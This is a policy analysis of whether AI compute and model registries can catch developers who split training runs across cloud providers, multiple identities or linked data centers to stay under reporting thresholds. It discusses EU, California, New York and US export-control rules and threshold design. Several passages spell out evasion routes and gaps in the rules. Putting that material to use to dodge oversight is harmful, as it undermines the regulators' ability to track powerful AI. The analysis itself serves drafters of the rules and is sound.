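# Does registering compute or model access deter evasion by splitting use across providers?

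## What is registered, and why splitting can hide it

A registry of AI computing is a record, open to a public authority, of the people and companies that use large amounts of computing power to build AI systems, or that use the most powerful of those systems. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and other jurisdictions have adopted or proposed duties that could supply information for such a record. The duty to register normally starts at a threshold amount of computing or access. The threshold spares small users the paperwork, but it also lets a large user avoid registering by splitting one activity among several providers and staying below the threshold at each. Researchers call this compute structuring, by analogy with breaking up a large bank transaction so that no part of it triggers a report.

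### Counting training compute

"Compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Developers use it first for training, in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) using a large body of text or other data, and later for deployment, in which the finished model answers requests. Regulators took an interest in compute because chips are physical objects, so an owner can refuse access to them and an outsider can count them, whereas anyone who has data, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it.

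The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into a model, and throughput is the number per second. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual way to estimate the total from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

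Peak speed is the speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, a common chip in large training runs, it is close to 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is typically between 20 and 60 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps of the calculation. Large runs usually last two to four months.

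A second way to estimate training compute needs no hardware figures. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40 percent utilization would need a little over two months to do that much work, so the two methods agree fairly well here, though they can differ by a factor of two.

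The methods differ in who can apply them, which matters for a registry. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, while a company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long.

### Rented chips and model accounts

Some developers own the chips they train on, but many others rent them from a provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, which runs the data center and bills for the hardware. To find out what providers know about their renters, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of a wider sample for *Governing Through the Cloud*. A provider has its customers' names, billing addresses and payment details. It also knows which hardware each customer reserved and for how many hours, and it measures power draw and the traffic between machines. It does not normally look at the customer's code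 or data.

A provider can work out from a customer's invoice alone the most compute that customer could have used on any single job. This maximum covers only the provider's own hardware, since anything the customer rented elsewhere is on another provider's invoice.

A person can also use a powerful model without renting chips. The model's developer, or a reseller, runs it on its own machines and sells access through an account. Heim and colleagues exclude this business from their definition of a "compute provider", so a registry built on their proposal would list people who rent hardware but not people who only buy access to models.

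### What a registry can list

A model registry lists training runs, or the models they produce, under the developer's name. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose national registries in *AI Model Registries*. Before releasing a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability), its developer would report the model's size, training compute, training data, hardware and any test results. The developer is the only party that always knows the total compute used, but it can hide a run by leaving it out. A model that is never released to the public would also stay off the list, because only release triggers the duty to register.

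Providers would supply the entries in a registry of computing customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) drew on banking to propose a scheme in which providers identify customers who use large amounts of advanced AI compute. These entries do not depend on the developer's honesty about the training run, but each covers only part of what the customer does. Heim and colleagues add that a technology company training on its own chips should count as its own customer. Otherwise, it could avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

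A registry of model users would list people and organizations with account access to a powerful model. Training compute is of little help in measuring their use, because the model has already been trained. The authority would have to add up something else, such as requests or spending, and a user could also split those across accounts at several companies.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry that would record AI chips and their owners. An authority could use it to learn which providers exist, but not who rents from them.

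### Registration and its neighbors

Registration is a duty to appear in a record. Unlike licensing, it does not give the authority a power to refuse. McKernon and colleagues advise against attaching licensing requirements or mandatory standards to a model registry. Under their proposal, businesses that build on a frontier model would still have to check that its developer had registered it, and developers who failed to register a model would be fined a percentage of their turnover. One of their comparisons is with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which requires suppliers to register substances they make or import above one tonne a year but requires special authorization only for substances of high concern.

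Reporting means sending information to an authority, often in response to a particular event, such as the start of a large training run. A registry may rely on such reports, but a provider can also keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant. Heim and colleagues call this record keeping and treat it separately from reporting.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are how a provider verifies who its customer is and who stands behind it. KYC may be the answer to evasion under a false name, and proposals often present it as the answer to evasion generally, but it doesn't add up a customer's use across providers. Four providers can each correctly identify the same customer without anyone learning how much compute that customer has rented in total.

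### Four providers and one run

Suppose the law requires registration above 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. A developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, twice the threshold, and rents from four providers that each supply 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Each provider compares only the amount it supplies with the threshold, finds that it is half, and so has nothing to register.

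Even the individual shares are large. At 40 percent utilization, the whole run needs about 64,000 H100s, or 16,000 at each provider, and each share exceeds the entire training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. At that rate, each provider would receive about $35 million from the customer in three months. A provider could hardly overlook such an account, but it would have no reason to think the account was a quarter of a larger run.

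Chip counts like these are rough. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 60,000 H100s at 34 percent utilization, but assuming a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second at the same utilization gives about 38,000. A registry that set its threshold in chips would have to resolve that discrepancy first.

Splitting can keep a run of total size C under a per-provider threshold T only if at least C/T providers can host a share, which limits how large a run it can hide. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. If so, and if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, even ten-way splitting could not keep a run above 10^27 FLOP out of the providers' separate records. It would still hide almost any run between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

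Splitting comes in three kinds:

- In sequence, each provider hosts one stretch of the training, starting from the partly trained model that the previous stretch produced.
- In parallel, several providers host parts of the same run at the same time, and the parts exchange data.
- Under several identities, one user appears as several customers, at different providers or at the same one.

Seferis and Fist describe splitting in sequence and in parallel, and Egan and Heim warn that a single entity can act as multiple customers. These kinds of splitting can be combined. Seferis and Fist also cover disguise, in which a customer makes training look like other work. Splitting hides a job's size, and disguise can make that size harder to work out because a registry will have trouble adding up parts it cannot identify as training.

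The same 5 × 10^25 FLOP leaves a different trace depending on how it is split. If the four providers take turns within the 90 days, each supplies all 64,000 chips for about three weeks, and its records show very high throughput over a short time. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate throughput as well as total FLOP for this reason. If the four work in parallel, each provider's records show a quarter of that throughput for the full 90 days, along with traffic to outside machines. If the use is split across several identities at one provider, neither pattern may be clear until someone links those identities.

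Parallel splitting was long impractical for large models because the chips in a run exchange so much data that developers had to keep them on one site. Low-communication training methods, in which separate groups of chips exchange data only occasionally, have relaxed this constraint. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite cut the traffic about 500-fold, but they used models of at most a billion parameters and four groups of eight chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The parallel version of the example, with 16,000 chips at each of four sites, extrapolates far beyond both results, though the sequential version needs no new training method.

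*The Closing Window* (2026) states that any training threshold depends on advanced models needing large, monitored clusters and on models below the threshold staying harmless. Splitting is relevant to the first condition because a large cluster can be well known to its provider and still host only part of a run.

### Lawful, visible, deterred

Splitting raises three questions that can have different answers: whether it is lawful, whether anyone can see it, and whether a registry deters it. Discussions of splitting tend to treat them as one question.

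A developer may rent from four providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips at any one of them. Whether this breaks a rule depends on what the legal duty applies to. If the law only tells providers to register customers who exceed 10^26 FLOP with them, then the providers in the example have complied, and so has the developer unless another rule forbids splitting. If the duty applies to the model, splitting makes no difference. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, takes the second approach and tells developers to count, as a general rule, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It allows a 30 percent error in the estimate, which is too small to bring a run at twice the threshold below it. A developer who splits such a run breaks the law only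 by failing to declare it.

Whether an authority can see split use depends on who holds which records. Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a total that a developer has declared from finding a run that nobody declared. With a declared total, the authority has a number to test and a company to question. To find an undeclared run, it has to notice that four unremarkable entries belong together, and in the example no provider even had to make an entry. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, assuming that the few capable providers check identities and share information on large jobs with one another or with a central body. They reasoned through scenarios and did not try the method on live providers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) adds that the defense fails if a provider cannot recognize training on its own chips.

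Whether a registry deters evasion depends on how likely a would-be evader thinks discovery is, what follows discovery, and how easily the same work could move to a route outside the registry (displacement). A registry could make every split visible and still deter nobody if there were no penalty or if an unregistered provider abroad had spare chips. It could also deter some people while missing most splits, so long as they overestimated its reach. Seferis and Fist aim instead for delay, which might slow a developer without deterring it. They suppose that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they count a scheme as "effectively safe" if it stretches the work to three years or more, by which time the leading models will have advanced.

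## Choosing what to count and where to set the threshold

Since 2023, governments have counted AI computing in three ways: by the total that goes into a model, by the amount a customer uses at one provider, and by the capacity a data center makes available. The choice matters because splitting a run across providers changes only some of these quantities.

| What the law counts | Splitting in sequence | Splitting in parallel | Several identities |
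|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged if the law treats the identities as one developer |
| Use at one provider | Falls at each provider | Falls at each provider | Falls for each apparent customer, even at a single provider |
| Capacity at a data center | Unchanged while the job is there | Falls at each site, unless the law adds linked sites together | Unchanged if the law pools all customers at the site |

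### The developer's total

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. This is close to the model registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, except that the duty to notify can begin before the model's release.

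California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and uses a threshold of 10^26. It requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, but it does not create a register. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and does create a register. Developers must register from November 2026, before the rest of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

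All three laws count the model's total, so the run in the four-provider example is over the threshold however the developer splits it. But splitting makes a false declaration harder to expose. Suppose the developer declared only 9 × 10^25. Each provider's records would show 5 × 10^25, which is consistent with the false figure, so an authority would need records from at least two providers to disprove it.

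The duty is therefore best defined by a total for the model, but that total works poorly for enforcement unless providers help.

### Use at one provider

The United States tried to get part of this information from providers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. It also directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

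The Department proposed rules for cloud providers in January 2024, including identity checks on foreign customers. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reports from US developers and cluster owners that would cover training runs under way or planned for the next six months. It had not finalized either proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The duty on cloud providers had the weakness shown in the four-provider example, and the order's temporary definition of a reportable model made it worse. The definition covered a model only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster in a single data center, with fast connections between the machines and a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A run split in parallel would have fallen outside the definition because no single data center hosted it.

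A definition that depends on one building might now miss honest developers too. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes developers' growing need to connect chips across buildings, campuses and regions, because one site may lack the power or cooling for all of them. Google's Virgo network, for example, is meant to let a whole campus work as a single system. As this becomes common, the definition will miss more large runs, whether or not anyone intends to evade it.

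The order also left open what counted as an operation. The 64,000 H100s in the four-provider example can perform about 6.4 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is below the order's capacity threshold, but twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which is above it. Whether the cluster had to be reported could therefore depend on which number format its owner used to calculate capacity.

### Capacity at a data center: the rule of November 2026

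On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". As an interim final rule, it is binding even though the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule is about licensing, so the bureau can refuse permission as well as collect information, but a registry could use the same unit of measurement. The rule is also the most detailed attempt so far to address splitting across sites in law.

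The rule responds to a gap in earlier controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore (National Law Review, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers containing them, or transfers them abroad. They need a license if they know the hardware is going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP".

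TPP stands for total processing performance and is a rating of a single chip:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

The rate is in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula has a factor of two because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Halving the bit length doubles the chip's speed, so the TPP stays the same, which removes the ambiguity in the 2023 order.

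Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000 takes 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The threshold equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16-bit precision, less than a hundredth of the capacity figure in the 2023 order.

This measure doesn't depend on how long the chips run. At 34 percent utilization, 700 H100s would produce about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP over three years, more than twice the EU's threshold for a model, without crossing 12,000,000 TPP. A customer who used 800 of them for a week would cross the TPP threshold. Providers can measure capacity more easily than a model's total compute, and without knowing which job the chips are running, but a patient user can do a great deal of computing at a site that stays below that threshold.

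#### Restricted companies and their suppliers

A company is restricted if it has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, or if its ultimate parent does. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore with a Chinese parent is therefore restricted.

Only the capacity available to these companies counts toward the threshold. A data center with 50,000 chips and no restricted customers needs no license under this section. The section also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The rule's narrow scope suits its purpose, but it would have major gaps as a general registry of large computing users.

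According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also covers an unrestricted data center customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to such a company. Otherwise a restricted company could rent through an intermediary and never appear in the data center's records. The data center may have to change its contracts to learn about these arrangements. It is less clear how much capacity to count when only a few of a customer's thousands of model users are restricted companies.

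Exporters must get enough information from the data center about its know-your-customer checks to show that they did not know of a prohibited use. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid it simply by not asking.

If the data center refuses to answer, or cannot, that is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", according to the rule quoted in the National Law Review. The exporter must then resolve the doubt before shipping or get a license. This approach is useful for any registry that depends on private companies for its information. It puts the burden of missing records on the parties who could have kept them, and a data center that keeps none may have trouble buying chips. It is much less useful against splitting, because the answers cover only what customers rent from that one data center.

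#### After the chips arrive

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center later starts providing restricted companies with more than the threshold amount, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. The operator then needs authorization, even if it had no part in importing the chips. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), exporters who ship without a license must tell the recipient about this duty.

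Data centers that already serve restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. They must have received it, not just applied for it, by February 17, 2027. The transition clause doesn't define "significant volume of compute power," but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the bureau means the 12,000,000 threshold.

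Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. This exemption requires somebody to judge what the chips are being used for, which counting capacity alone would not.

The same rule creates records that look more like a registry. It requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with US headquarters if the exporter files monthly reports. These reports must list the parties, their ultimate parent companies, and the product, quantity and TPP. The bureau will learn from the reports where many chips have gone, but not who later rents time on them.

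### When two data centers count as one

Suppose a restricted company rents 700 H100s at each of two data centers outside the United States. Each site provides 700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP and would need 58 more chips to exceed the threshold. Together they provide about 22.2 million TPP. Whether anyone needs a license under the new section depends on whether the two sites are "linked data centers".

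Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition as requiring networking infrastructure that connects the sites so they "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Both digital and physical links count. The quoted wording sets no maximum distance and does not mention common ownership, so the test is how the sites work together.

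Some arrangements clearly count as linked. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart by optical fiber and sells them as one logical cluster. If two sites abroad with 700 chips each worked this way, the restricted company's access would be well over the threshold.

At the other extreme, the two sites might run separate jobs on separate data and have no way to move work between them. Such sites would probably not be linked even if one company owned both. Legal 500's conclusion that operators cannot evade the rule by splitting capacity across sites therefore holds only if the sites operate together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers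 from the rest.

In the hard case for a registry, which lies between these, unrelated companies own the two sites and the customer's own software coordinates one training run across them, occasionally exchanging data over the internet. The two groups of chips are digitally connected and share a workload. Each may also hold a copy of the model, which is arguably replicated data. But the sites' operators have not pooled anything. Neither can send its other customers' work to the other site, and the phrase "as a unified whole" seems to describe the facilities rather than one customer's use of them.

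The wording does not settle this case or make clear whether a site must do all three things on the list. The quoted definition joins them with "and", but Katten's summary uses "or", which would make many more sites count as linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect the definition to be hard to apply and recommend that companies document their method.

Even if the bureau decided that such sites were linked, it would still have to show that the operator knew. An operator who sees 700 chips in use and some outside traffic may not know that another 700 are involved. Splitting in sequence is even harder to bring within the definition. If the customer finishes at one site and takes the partly trained model to the next, the sites never work together and the customer never has access to more than 11.1 million TPP at once.

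Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule is also unclear on whether a data center operator must add together the computing power rented by separate restricted customers at one site. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s there, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, but neither company exceeds the threshold alone. Pooling all restricted customers would defeat attempts to split use among several identities at that site, but only if the operator recognized each of them as restricted. It would also catch small, unconnected customers.

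To cover a customer who splits a job across providers, a drafter could count all the capacity used for that job, whoever owns it, instead of counting by building. The operators would then need some way to learn how much capacity the others were supplying.

### Disputed authority

The November rule may not survive in its present form. In 2009, the bureau advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale read the new rule as apparently expanding the bureau's authority from chip exports to a service that non-US companies provide with the chips.

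The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a change in the law. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by November 18, 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

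The bureau can argue that it is still regulating the chips, because the license requirement applies to their export or transfer, and export control agencies have long restricted how buyers may use goods. This argument is strongest at the time of sale and weaker when the chips have been in the same building for two years and only the renter changes.

The rule's treatment of earlier deployments is also open to challenge. A 2023 control covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. The bureau now says this control always covered chips in a third country if a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's computing. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

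That 50 percent test is a poor model for a registry. A customer using 700 chips takes up 70 percent of a 1,000-chip data center but 7 percent of a 10,000-chip one, though it gets the same amount of computing from both. That share measures the customer's importance to the data center, which has little to do with what the customer can train.

### How low to set the threshold

The thresholds in these laws differ greatly in height once they are in the same unit. Assume a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100 and a utilization of 34 percent. Over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, 758 chips then yield:

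758 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is one-fiftieth of 10^26. The next table applies the same assumptions to four per-provider thresholds, for a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The costs use Erben and colleagues' estimate of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP.

| Threshold per provider (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Fewest shares that keep the run unregistered | Rough cost of one share |
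|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 38,000 | 2 | $70 million |
| 10^25 | 3,800 | 20 | $7 million |
| 2 × 10^24 | 760 | 100 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 | 38 | 2,000 | $70,000 |

With a threshold of 10^26, a developer can hide the run by splitting it between two providers. If the threshold were 2 × 10^24, the developer would need a hundred providers, and would have to manage a hundred contracts and keep a hundred groups of chips working on one model. The four-group experiments with low-communication training don't show that a hundred groups would work well, and each additional provider might fail, ask questions or talk to the authorities.

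The gain is smaller than it looks in the table because a lower threshold also makes it easier to find a provider for each share. Seferis and Fist's assumption that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training applies to very large clusters. Many more companies can supply 760 chips, and still more can supply 38. Lowering the threshold hinders splitting only if the number of shares a run needs grows faster than the number of providers that could host one. Smaller shares are also less conspicuous, since a provider would surely investigate a new customer who wanted to spend $70 million but handles $70,000 accounts routinely.

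A low threshold would also burden people who are not trying to evade anything. A threshold of 38 H100s, or about five standard servers, would bring university laboratories and small companies into the register, and a moderately well-funded startup could reach even 760 chips. Since a provider's measurements of capacity do not separate training from other work, the register would also include companies that run finished models for their customers, simulate molecules or render films. The authority would have to search more entries for the few that belonged together, and would have more chances to link unrelated ones.

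Even with a high threshold, the register will not stay short indefinitely. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. They expect the number of models added to grow each year. A register of computing customers, rather than models, could be longer at the same threshold because not all large customers train models.

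Using two thresholds could ease the trade-off. Providers could keep basic records on customers above a low threshold, perhaps near the 12,000,000 TPP of the November rule, and customers would have to register only if their combined use passed a much higher one. Customers between the two thresholds would not have to register, but their records would preserve evidence of splitting that an authority could check later. This would work only if somebody could add up the records across providers.

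### What a fixed threshold loses over time

Training methods improve, so developers need less computing each year to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement halves every h months, the compute needed after t months is:

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months (h), with a plausible range of five to 14. They used language models released between 2012 and 2023. At eight months, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 27 months, and a developer could then stay below the original threshold without splitting its use across providers. The same tenfold drop would take about 17 months at the low end of the range and nearly four years at the high end, which leaves considerable uncertainty about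 how often to revise a law.

More recent work suggests that the rate depends on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same period, over which the earlier estimate implied that training had become 22,000 times as efficient. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution, and could explain a gain of less than tenfold. Adding other innovations from published research brought the total to less than 100-fold.

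Most of the remaining progress came from the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing. Including it brings the gain that can be explained to about 6,930-fold for large models. A 100-fold gain over 11 years means that the computing needed halves every 20 months and falls tenfold in five and a half years. A threshold for very large runs may therefore erode much faster than one for small runs, and applying the eight-month figure to a small developer probably exaggerates what that developer can do. Both estimates stop in 2023, before developers began to put large amounts of computing into training models to reason at length, so neither is a safe basis for scheduling revisions today.

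DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released soon afterwards, in December 2024, is a good example of erosion. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed it on standard tests of knowledge with less than a sixth of the computing.

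A capacity threshold would have treated this run differently. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same TPP rating, for a total of about 32 million TPP. That is nearly three times the threshold in the November rule. The rule does not cover the hardware DeepSeek used in China, but if DeepSeek had rented the same chips at one data center in Malaysia, the data center would have needed a license. Because the capacity threshold is low, better methods will take longer to make it irrelevant.

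Better chips create the opposite problem. It now takes only 334 B200s to match the capacity of 758 H100s, and as the price of computing falls, more ordinary businesses will be able to afford 12,000,000 TPP. A fixed threshold therefore covers more harmless users each year, while the minimum computing needed to produce a dangerous model falls. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the harmless users, but it would also allow more dangerous models to be built below it.

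Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep a registry manageable. This threshold makes sense for watching the leading developers, but less so for tracking a particular dangerous ability, because it would rise while the compute needed for that ability fell. Setting it also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which the developer may not disclose.

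### Legal gaps and their repair

Better algorithms can weaken a compute threshold without anyone intending it. Developers can also organize their work so that less of their compute counts toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can have this effect, all of which have ordinary engineering uses. A developer may fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. It may use an old model to help train a new one, or enlarge a trained model instead of starting again. It may also give a finished model more compute when it answers, to get better results without more training.

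In the first three cases, some of the computing behind a model's abilities was used for an earlier model, so a law that counts only the latest training run would miss it. Counting the computing from the model's whole history would fix this, and recent laws partly do so. California includes later fine-tuning and other material changes in a model's total. The EU's AI Act includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and the Commission's guidelines generally count any computing that contributed to the model's capabilities.

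Counting compute becomes harder when the earlier model came from someone else. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the same person used, so a company that continues training another developer's model might stay below the threshold even if the model's total training compute exceeds it. Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Smaller modifications don't change who has those duties. A series of small changes by different companies could therefore add up to a large improvement that nobody has to declare, and records from computing providers would do little to reveal this kind of splitting among developers.

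The fourth technique falls outside training totals. A law could count the computing a model uses to answer requests, but that amount depends on how many people use the model and how hard their questions are, and it is a poor measure of what the model can do for any one of them. Capacity thresholds cover this use because they apply regardless of what the chips are doing.

Legislators have also given authorities ways to change the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. The US export controls of January 2025 tried to build the adjustment into the rule itself. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* restricted the export of certain closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the parameters private. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an entry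 in a database of AI laws, records that the threshold for these models was adjustable. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November rule rescinded most of it.

The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, on grounds such as its abilities or how widely people use it. That would let the Commission act on a small but capable model, or on one whose developer had understated its training compute, once it knew the model existed.

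## Identifying the customer behind several accounts

An authority can add up a customer's use only if it knows which entries belong to that customer. Suppose the four providers in the earlier example all send their records to a central registry, but the developer has rented through four companies with different names. The registry then lists four customers with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. Every provider has reported accurately, but no listed customer reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

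Central records change what limits this kind of evasion. Without them, the number of capable providers limits how large a run a developer can hide. Once an authority combines the records, the limit becomes:

largest hidden run = threshold × number of apparent customers

When one customer poses as several, deterrence depends on how hard it is to create another customer that a provider will accept. The scarcity of providers no longer helps, because a single provider could host all the apparent customers.

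An authority can miss a link between accounts, which leaves one customer's entries separate and the total too low, or make a false link, which adds together the use of unrelated customers. It tends to find out about false links because the customers object, but a missed link can last for years because the only person who knows about it may be the one who benefits.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would require customer checks by providers with enough advanced chips for a customer to cross a threshold of total FLOP. They suggested starting at the amount used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models, and reviewing the figure regularly. At the GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, each of the four shares in the example would be large enough for a full check. The developer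 would need to split the compute into ten shares to avoid full checks.

Egan and Heim propose that billing records trigger warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would have to finish its checks before the customer crossed the threshold, or else cut off access. Billed compute also includes experiments, which can bring a project's total to two to four times the compute of the training run. A customer could therefore trigger a check while training a model well below the threshold.

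The provider would record the company's name, legal form, registered address, directors and senior managers, with proof of incorporation and a unique identifier such as a tax number. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would record names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It would check these details against official registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it, then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose.

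The provider would keep most of this information. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance because it was on a sanctions list, had strong ties to a country of concern, could not explain its funding, or wanted far more computing than current leading models need. A developer with clear ownership and an order of typical size for the industry would not appear in any government record. To turn the scheme into a registry, drafters would have to require providers to send the government a basic entry for every customer above the threshold.

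Providers would also share information to find customers who buy from several of them. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask for official guidance and, if necessary, a law protecting the exchanges. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The basic form finds only exact matches, so it would miss a customer who gave each company a different name.

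### From proposal to draft rule

Three months after Egan and Heim's paper, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a customer-identification rule that took up part of their idea but applied it to a different set of customers. Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on very large customers, American or foreign. The Department wanted US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers, storage and networks) to verify the identity of their foreign customers, large or small. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers and their foreign resellers would have needed written programs for collecting, verifying and keeping this information.

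The identity checks go back to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that only part of the proposal came from Biden's 2023 order. Trump's later revocation of the Biden order therefore left the original basis for checking foreign customers in place. Even so, the Commerce Department did not move quickly. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which describes the text as of March 2025, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The November 2026 export rule has since introduced some customer checks indirectly, through chip exporters.

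### Declared and verified names

The cheapest registry would accept whatever name a customer gave. It would fail to link the accounts of a customer who used two names, and both entries would look complete. Other details might reveal the error, such as a company number that does not exist or two listed customers who pay from the same bank account. Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for such duplicates, to stop customers from getting around their terms and conditions.

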